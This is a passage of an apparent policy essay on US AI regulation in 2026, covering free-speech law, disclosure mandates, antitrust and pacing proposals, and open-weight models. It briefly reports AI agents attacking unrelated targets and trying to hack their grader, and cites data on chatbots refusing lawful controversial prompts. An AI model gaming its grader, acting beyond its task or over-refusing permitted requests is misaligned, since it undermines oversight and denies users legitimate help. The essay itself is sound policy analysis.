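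Secrecy that a company chooses also weakens accountability. *The Progressive* could contest the order against it in court, but a bank that wants to know whether its systems are exposed cannot appeal against a company's decision to say nothing. The choice is also free only if the company could have refused to keep quiet, which may be difficult for a developer that depends on the government for a licence or a contract. Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon involves a related complaint about official pressure.

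### Publishing code and weights

The main case on computer code began when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it. The State Department classed the program as a munition, so he needed an arms-export licence to put it on the internet. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for him in 1999. It found that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain their ideas. It therefore held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, and an unlawful one, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants could not get prompt court review.

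In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, which people often cite for the claim that code is speech, the panel expressly said that it was not treating all software as expressive. The full court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption export rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that judges should also consider what the code can do. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech, but held that the government could regulate its function.

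Model weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than source code, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation and that a computer can use immediately. A developer could answer that researchers study and modify published weights, and share their results by publishing weights of their own. That argument might win some protection, but under the reasoning in *Corley* a government could still restrict weights because of what they do. A ban on releasing models that can carry out cyberattacks would be easier to defend than a ban on releasing models that produce unwelcome opinions.

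*Bernstein* is also relevant to how Congress might draft a power to block model releases. Since a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court has required censors who want to stop a film to go to court quickly and prove their case. Anthropic's text would require the government to persuade a judge before blocking a release. If judges treated a model's release as speech, that text would be much more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than the Senate draft of September 2026.

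### What models say and what users may read

No court has finally decided whether a model's output is speech. The best-known ruling came in a suit against Character Technologies, brought after the suicide of a teenager who had used its chatbot heavily. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". But according to the Free Speech Center, she also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The case later settled.

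*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the first part of this ruling plainly wrong because words strung together are speech. A judge could reasonably ask who the speaker is, but the company had avoided that issue by relying on its users' rights. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* sets out the opposite view, that a language model's output isn't speech because the model assembles likely sequences of words without meaning to communicate anything.

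*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Bartholdi, 2026) offers two grounds for protection that don't require the machine to have rights. One is editorial control. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as their own expression, and Bartholdi argues that developers make similar choices when they select training data and set a model's limits. This argument works well for answers the developer intended but badly for the outputs that most worry safety researchers. A developer that has tried to stop its model from explaining how to make a nerve agent can hardly call the explanation its own message.

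The other ground for objecting to such rules is the right to receive information, which does not depend on who is speaking. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that users have the same right to the information chatbots provide, but accepts that governments may regulate chatbots if they tailor the rules to the harm. This seems the better argument because it strongly protects a user who wants to read about a war or a vaccine, and gives much less protection to one who wants working instructions for a weapon.

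Some judges may resist both grounds. In August 2026 a California judge refused to block a state law on addictive feeds, ruling that personalised feeds for minors are a "mirror" of users' own interests and not speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A chatbot also responds to its user, but it composes new sentences, so the comparison is only partial.

An appeals court may soon have to decide how far a state can regulate AI output. Minnesota has banned AI tools that let users create realistic nude images of identifiable people. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, explains that the state can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows this, and that the law imposes strict liability, so a company can be liable even if it did not intend or know about the image. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued three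 days before the law took effect in August 2026. A trial judge refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

On 2 October the Eighth Circuit appeals court suspended Minnesota's ban on AI nudification while xAI appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it reveals little about how the appeal will end. Still, a safety law that fined a developer whenever its model produced weapons instructions, however careful the developer had been, would raise the same strict liability problem.

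### Forcing developers to disclose

Even the disclosure requirements in the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois raise a free-speech problem, because requiring a company to publish something regulates its speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts may apply, two of them named after Supreme Court cases about advertising.

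| Test | Where it applies | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The usual starting point when a law dictates what a speaker says | It is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | It is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

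Most disclosure laws survive the *Zauderer* test, but courts have been narrowing its use since 2018, when the Supreme Court held that notices about abortion were too controversial to qualify. The Ninth Circuit has upheld a warning that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines, but it has rejected cancer warnings about two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the risk. A law that makes developers describe the risk of an AI catastrophe would be vulnerable to the same objection, since experts disagree about that risk much more.

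Nobody appears to have brought a First Amendment case against the three frontier-AI laws. The closest challenge is xAI's suit against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, including its sources and approximate size. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that xAI accuses the state of violating its free speech rights, destroying its trade secrets and writing a vague law. The last two claims threaten other transparency laws less than the speech claim does.

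In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013, California's AI training-transparency law. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the *Zauderer* test, which is easier for the state to meet, and warned that xAI might yet win. On 18 November, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse his decision. The court had not ruled by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

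Not all free-speech organisations side with xAI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* argues that governments should have "substantial leeway" to require accurate information about commercial products. On this view, disclosure serves the purpose of free speech because citizens cannot debate systems they know nothing about.

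A ruling on California's climate laws gives some idea of which AI disclosure rules the Ninth Circuit might allow. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that in November 2026 the court let the state require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. By analogy, a duty to report that a model escaped its test environment looks fairly likely to survive a legal challenge, while a duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk looks less likely to. A duty to publish an existing safety policy probably falls in between. In 2024 the same court blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled hate speech and misinformation, but suggested that the state could make them disclose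 their existing policies.

A broad victory for xAI could lead courts to strike down disclosure duties, which take little power from anyone, while leaving chip controls in place because those regulate conduct. Legislators who still wanted to act might then turn to measures that restrict liberty more, or to confidential reports that only officials can read.

### The fear of censorship

Critics also worry about how safety rules will change once officials are used to enforcing them. Inserra (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes two ways regulation could narrow debate. Rules that are expensive to follow keep out new companies, leaving users with the few viewpoints that large developers tolerate. Other rules press developers to keep their models from producing misinformation or hate speech, categories that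 can easily include lawful opinions. Inserra argues that users can switch chatbots much more easily than they can leave a social network, so competition should correct bias if regulators don't reduce the number of chatbots to choose from.

*People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, from the American free-speech group FIRE, uses the term "Preemptive Safetyism" for the habit of blocking speech before anyone has created it. It cites tests of six major chatbots on 268 prompts about controversial but lawful subjects. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts in 2024 and about 25% a year later. The companies mostly chose these refusals themselves, so they are evidence of excessive caution rather than state censorship. The drop in refusals also gives some support to Inserra's faith in competition.

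R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China* gives the example of a Colorado law requiring developers of some high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the law pressed developers to make their models reflect the state's moral views. R Street favors punishing fraud, extortion and defamation when they happen over supervising model output in advance.

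In *Who Aligns the Aligners?* (2026), Preston Byrne, a lawyer who represents clients in disputes with foreign internet regulators, objects to Amodei's September 2026 proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. He compares the evaluators to the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertising industry body that a congressional committee accused of working with regulators to pressure Twitter over what its users could say. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Byrne replies that the Constitution protects speech but not accounting fraud, and that software written without criminal intent is generally protected expression.

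That last claim is too broad. The *Bernstein* panel declined to go that far, and the magazine in *Corley* lost even though it was reporting on the program it posted. Dangerous instructions have never had full protection. In 1997 an appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals. Since 1999 federal law has made it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student intends to use it for one.

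But these precedents depend on intent or knowledge, and a developer usually has neither when a stranger misuses its chatbot. They show the government may punish people for giving some instructions, but they don't settle whether it may require every developer to filter its model's answers beforehand. The two sides still nearly agree about the most dangerous material. Inserra himself says companies should stop their models from producing malware or instructions for biological weapons.

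Byrne's comparison is most convincing when an evaluator's task is vague. An evaluator checking whether a model can help make a virus has no reason to look at its political answers, but one told to assess "harm to society" might. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. But it also rejected a suit over government pressure on social media companies because, as Inserra recounts, the plaintiffs could not show they had the right to sue. Informal pressure on an AI developer might be equally hard to challenge, so a short, fixed list of dangers written into the statute would be a better safeguard than a later lawsuit.

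### China's combined rules

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, combine safety duties with political censorship. One article requires providers to prevent discrimination, respect privacy and uphold "core socialist values", and forbids content that incites people to subvert state power. Services offered to the public must undergo a security assessment if they could influence opinion.

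A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets tests for these duties. It lists 31 risks, from political subversion to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. A provider must keep a bank of questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The model must also refuse no more than 5% of a second set of questions that it should answer. FIRE notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, avoids subjects such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen massacre even when people use it in the West.

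The Chinese system shows that the same testing methods can serve safety or censorship. A regulator who can require a model to refuse 95% of questions about poisons can apply the same rule to questions about a massacre by changing the list of topics. China censored its press and internet long before it had chatbots to regulate, so its system does not show that safety testing leads to censorship. Its courts are not independent of the ruling party, and its citizens cannot vote out the people who write the list.

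Governments can pressure AI companies into restricting political speech even in democracies with elections and independent courts, such as India. FIRE recounts that India's government complained that Google's Gemini chatbot had broken the law by giving an unflattering answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Google then limited what Gemini would say about him for much of 2024. R Street adds that a model trained to evade some subjects becomes less trustworthy on others. That is plausible, but R Street offers no measurements, and Chinese developers have built very capable models under rules that require such evasion.

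### What the public wants

Public opinion may do little to protect AI speech. FIRE's article reports a survey of 33 countries by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank. In every country, fewer than half of respondents supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Support for deepfakes of politicians never exceeded 38%. In every country except Taiwan, respondents most often said that governments and companies should regulate such content together.

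Americans are divided over whether to restrict speech to prevent misinformation, and many don't trust the government to do it fairly. In a May 2025 FIRE poll, 47% prioritized free speech in politics even if it meant tolerating some deception, while 41% prioritized protecting people from misinformation. But 69% were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials. Since 41% and 69% add up to 110%, at least a tenth of respondents prioritized protection from misinformation but also worried that officials would abuse the rules.

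Both surveys came from organisations that campaign for free speech, although the results do little to support their cause. The questions covered offensive and political content. Someone who wants a chatbot to be allowed to mock a religion may still want it to refuse to explain how to culture anthrax, so the results are weak evidence about support for the narrower limits that most safety researchers propose.

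## Do AI safety rules weaken competition?

Inserra hopes that users will abandon a biased chatbot for a better one, but they can do so only if several companies still offer chatbots. Safety rules can reduce that choice if they cost small companies proportionately more, delay new products, turn established companies' methods into law, or let rivals agree to compete less. Critics of AI regulation often allege regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules or regulators to serve their own interests. A company can gain from a rule that burdens it if the rule burdens its competitors more.

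### Costs, licences and standards

Suppose a law makes every developer spend $10 million a year on testing, audits and reports. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, and 20% for one with $50 million. If each would otherwise have made a profit of 15% of revenue, the large company still makes almost 15%, but the small one loses 5%. A cost that grows with sales, such as a fee for each user, would not have this effect.

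A licence also makes companies wait. A start-up with twelve months of cash uses a third of it during a four-month wait for approval, while its established rivals keep selling their existing models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* offers an analogy from medicine, in which the makers of new drugs design an approval process so expensive that no generic version can enter the market.

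David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. But an industry can thrive without being very competitive. Amodei took aircraft certification as his model, and two companies, Boeing and Airbus, build most of the world's large airliners. The high cost of designing an airliner probably explains this more than certification does, and training costs may likewise limit the number of frontier AI developers more than any safety law would.

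A company also gains when the law requires something it already does. If a leading developer already spends the $10 million, the law adds nothing to its costs, but a rival that spends nothing yet has to pay the full amount. Karpf (2026) makes this charge against Anthropic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, as the company wants the government to require testing and auditing that the company has already adopted. The risk to competition grows if companies help to run the regulator. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) notes a report that the White House was considering a watchdog for frontier models based on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could draw on expertise that officials lack, but the largest developers have much of that expertise.

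Being allowed to coordinate could be worth even more to them. Suppose three developers each spend $10 billion a year on training, mainly to keep up with one another. If they agree to slow down, each might save $4 billion while charging the same subscription price for a product that improves less. They would profit even if the agreement made nobody safer, so an outsider could not tell from the slowdown alone whether its purpose was safety.

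### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September 2026, is a concrete example of this problem. It called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training. In 2023, Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026, he believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

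Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

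His plan has three elements:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give a team from an outside organisation, such as the testing group METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how models were trained as well as how they behaved once finished.
- **Coordination among developers in democracies.** The companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government support because it was legally difficult.
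- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, without waiting for its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that the evaluators had begun work. He also proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators and set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

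Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Coordination is attractive as a way to end a race because no company falls behind by being careful, but the same protection from losing ground to competitors attracts companies to cartels.

The plan could nevertheless help smaller rivals. Suppose the leaders advance at half their normal speed for two years, while a developer one year behind them continues at full speed. The leaders make one year's worth of normal progress and the smaller developer makes two, so the gap disappears. The leaders therefore have a commercial reason to want everyone bound by the same limit, and also a safety reason, because the smaller developer's model would by then be as dangerous as theirs.

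Karpf's most detailed objection concerns the evaluators. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf points out that banks admit them only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also argues that an evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there, and that one who earns as much will probably depend on people who have invested in the company. Karpf compares this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

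The comparison is a good argument against relying on voluntary evaluators. It describes what Amodei wants less fairly, since he asked governments to make other frontier companies match Anthropic's commitment. But making evaluations compulsory would not alone solve the problem of pay, because Enron's audits were compulsory too. The evaluator would also need an income that the company could not cut off. An organisation with teams inside several developers would also need strict confidentiality rules, or rivals could learn each other's plans through it.

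### The Banks–Schiff antitrust exemption

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, automatically. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", asking whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. Because this test weighs effects on competition, a safety benefit does not easily count. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. In June 2026 Felstead argued in Lawfare that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to AI companies and is also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

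Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four paying subscribers sued the companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs argue that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind formed an illegal agreement with Amodei by publicly endorsing his proposals on the day he published them, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. Public endorsements are weaker evidence of an agreement than a secret contract would be. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

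A bill to create an exemption was already before Congress. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. It would protect companies that share information about defined AI security risks, including theft by China, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI. The "exclusive purpose" of either activity would have to be reducing those risks, and a company relying on the exemption in court would have to prove that it was.

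*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The bill's supporters include Google, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Most of their statements are about sharing information on threats, so they are weak evidence of support for agreed slowdowns.

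The senators also announced stronger protections for competition than the bill contains. They described an explicit prohibition on price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation and boycotts, but in the bill that prohibition applies only to the exemption for sharing information. An agreement to fix prices would almost certainly fail the exclusive-purpose test anyway. But an agreement not to release a type of model limits what customers can buy, and a court might find it hard to distinguish from an agreement to divide a market.

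Companies planning a joint delay would have to notify the Justice Department's antitrust chief in writing beforehand. They would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period and no limit on how long the delay could last. The department would have to keep the notice from the public, including the customers and smaller rivals most likely to spot a false safety claim. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies could not prove their purpose, or if the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall. These checks are useful but depend heavily on how willing the department is to challenge powerful companies.

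According to PolicySoup's *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026), the Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, where it remained in late July. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for a House companion bill. In September Amodei was still asking for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies could begin without one.

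The Trump administration has been hostile to antitrust exemptions for AI companies. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and antitrust exemptions, though Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he was giving a personal opinion. Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from the other side of politics in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse".

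In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a business lobby's survey of experts with varied politics, the most common answer was that AI companies need no antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety but would benefit from official guidance. The Justice Department can already review a proposed agreement and say whether it intends to challenge it. One contributor warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought guidance was safer than a statute because it is easier for an agency to withdraw. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also finds that existing law allows more cooperation than the debate suggests.

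Doing nothing also causes harm, and small companies may suffer more from it. Just Security describes in-house lawyers who can't confidently let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems, and suggests that start-ups find the legal review even harder to afford. Timely legal guidance would solve much of this. Sharing a warning about stolen model weights does little to reduce competition, so it needs far less scrutiny than an agreement to delay products.

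### How much self-interest proves

Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but argues that his safety concerns come second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he wrote. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports the suspicion that OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals are partly meant to protect their position against smaller rivals, and cites criticism from Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller developer. Gomez also has a commercial interest in the outcome.

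Defenders of the proposals reply that size thresholds, which both Anthropic's framework and state laws use, exempt small developers. In the earlier example, the company with $50 million in revenue would pay nothing, and one that had just reached the framework's revenue threshold of $500 million would pay 2%. The exemption removes most of the danger to start-ups but helps a growing challenger less, since it would face the full cost once it crossed the threshold and might prefer to sell itself to a larger company.

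Another reply is that the rules would bind the companies asking for them. Under its own proposed framework, Anthropic would have to publish regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators, like every other company covered. This shows that Anthropic is willing to accept some burden, but the same rules can still favor a company that already meets them.

Amodei's views on liability and state law are better evidence against the simplest version of the charge. Amodei, as quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that obeying a federal safety law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits, and that states should be free to impose stricter rules in most areas. A company that cared only about its own protection would normally want immunity and one set of national rules. But many different state laws would raise fixed costs, which a large company might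 bear more easily than a small one.

A motive doesn't refute an argument. A smoke alarm maker profits from a law requiring alarms, but whether the law saves lives depends on how fires spread and how well the alarms work. Lawfare likewise advises policymakers to consider Amodei's views with healthy scepticism, while acknowledging that he has "significant skin in the game". Motive matters more when the interested company is the only source of evidence, so claims about a model that only Anthropic can examine need outside confirmation, whereas the OpenAI incident would be worrying whoever cited it. The concern also extends beyond one executive, since Willison counts 1,324 employees of frontier companies who signed a letter on pacing in July, though many of them presumably own shares in their employers.

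### What happened under earlier rules

Research suggests that regulatory capture can weaken safety rules as well as make them too strict. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen identified agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers discuss, as a main channel of industry influence. Thirteen mentioned advocacy and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. These are informed opinions from a small group and don't measure how often lobbying succeeds. But they show why critics of a law can't assume that the absence of that law reflects the public interest.

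Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, provides harder evidence about competition. It restricts how organisations of all sizes use personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 leading websites' use of outside technology suppliers for services such as advertising and traffic measurement. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers for European visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, largely because Google's and Facebook's relative shares grew.

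The overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators examined most closely. One plausible reason for the initial change is that websites thought a well-known supplier was safer under an unfamiliar law. Hospitals and banks might likewise choose a well-known AI developer if they feared liability for using a model from a company that regulators had not examined.

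*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It attributes the loss of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Some of the lost apps may have been unpopular or handled data poorly. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can predict which small product will become a serious competitor.

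These findings apply best to an AI law that covers every developer, or every business that uses AI, and are a poor guide to one that covers only a few frontier companies. The GDPR also restricted data, which many small companies had to get from others but the largest platforms could often collect themselves. Testing whether a model can help make weapons does not restrict a rival's supplies in this way. If training a frontier model costs $500 million and the required tests cost $5 million, the tests raise the cost of entry by only 1%. A long or unpredictable wait for a licence could still harm competition much more than the tests.

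### Concentration without safety rules

Critics on the left object that arguments between supporters of "open" and "safe" AI do little to change corporate power. Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue this in *Why "Open" AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters*. They accept that people can inspect, reuse and build on the most open systems. But a developer who downloads a model for free still needs computing power, data and skilled workers, and a few large companies control much of the computing power. They conclude that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in AI, and that companies use claims about both openness and safety to influence policy in their favour.

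Repealing every AI safety rule would not create an open market, because frontier developers would still face enormous training costs, and many would still have to rent chips from companies that sell competing models. Karpf describes the present situation, with few rules and a handful of companies racing for customers and investment, as "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He cites Lina Khan's argument that the FTC, which she chaired before Ferguson, could already do far more to hold AI companies responsible for harm.

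Even if this critique is right, a badly designed licence can make a concentrated market worse. The critique gives governments reasons to use competition policy alongside safety rules, for example by blocking mergers between developers or stopping cloud companies from favouring their own models. Governments could also pay for the required tests of smaller developers' models, so that those developers don't bear the fixed cost.

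## Should the most capable AI models be free to download?

Publishing a model's weights can spread AI more widely than any competition law, because everyone who downloads them has a working copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the benefits. Users can run the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks and pay only for the computing. They can also rely on it, because no provider can change or withdraw their copy. Researchers can study the weights directly, which some safety research requires.

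The drawback is the loss of control that Bengio and colleagues warned about. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for suspicious requests, ban users, repair a broken safeguard or take the model offline. It permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights.

### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the model approached the performance of the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) cites reports that the Trump administration was soon considering a ban on Chinese open models. The administration wanted to prevent a crippling cyberattack and keep the American lead. Another option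 was to sanction Chinese companies accused of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed over the weekend, and Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Anthropic did not sign, and David Sacks and others accused it of using safety to defend its business. Nvidia also had a commercial interest, since it sells the chips that open models run on.

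Amodei answered on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The table sets his statement beside the letter.

| Issue | The letter | Amodei's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Access and competition | Start-ups and universities can build on advanced models, and competition keeps power out of a few hands | Agrees, at least for some uses, and calls models without dangerous abilities "a public good" |
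| Customers' control | Organisations keep their own data and avoid dependence on one provider | Agrees |
| Loss of control | Developers cannot control released weights, and modified versions are hard to trace | Agrees, and adds that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply |
| Safeguards | Many outsiders can find flaws and develop protections | Doubts that open weights necessarily make this easier |
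| Attack and defence | Defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use | Thinks wide access may well help attackers more, above all in biology |
| Distillation | It is a normal technique, and the law should target only unlawful extraction | Governments should crack down on industrial-scale operations |
| Government's task | Widen access to compute and avoid premature restrictions | Require tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and tighten chip controls |

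Neither side wanted a ban, so they were closer than the quarrel suggested. Amodei argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". An attacker would download the weights anyway. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, and such a government could keep its weights secret.

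They disagreed more seriously about evidence. The signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wanted developers to test for danger before release. Waiting until harm is demonstrated is tolerable for fraud or faulty software but not for a pandemic. However, a government that acts sooner needs some other standard of proof, or it could block almost anything.

### What Washington did next

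On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the public could not read the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials expected access to models up to 30 days before release. It also reported that the meetings had covered open models, though its sources gave no details. Developers outside the meetings therefore could not consult the framework to find out whether they were allowed to publish their model weights.

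Congress concentrated on what the government itself buys. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes two proposals that had not become law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would apply a similar rule to the Defense Department. That section names ten Chinese developers and also covers "derivative" models, such as a Chinese model that an American company has retrained and renamed.

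At that point the US government had neither banned Chinese open models from the commercial market nor blacklisted their developers over distillation. Sacks suggested that American companies' technical defences against distillation might make government action less necessary. The administration did tighten chip controls in November. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported new limits on the remote use of advanced American chips.

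The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation on 20 November. They found that American companies already used Chinese open models widely, often in ways that were hard to track, because no American open model matched them on price and performance. The committees compared this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. They recommended building an American alternative, finding out which models were in use and penalising illicit extraction.

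These measures mostly address dependence on China and hidden faults in Chinese models. A government restricts liberty much less by declining to buy a product than by banning it for everybody, although Zhou expects contractors to avoid Chinese models even in work unrelated to the government. But procurement rules leave the weights online, so they do almost nothing to stop attackers from using them. The MONITOR Act's licence requirement would apply to American developers who wanted to publish an advanced model, but the Act was still a bill in December.

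### What does an open model add?

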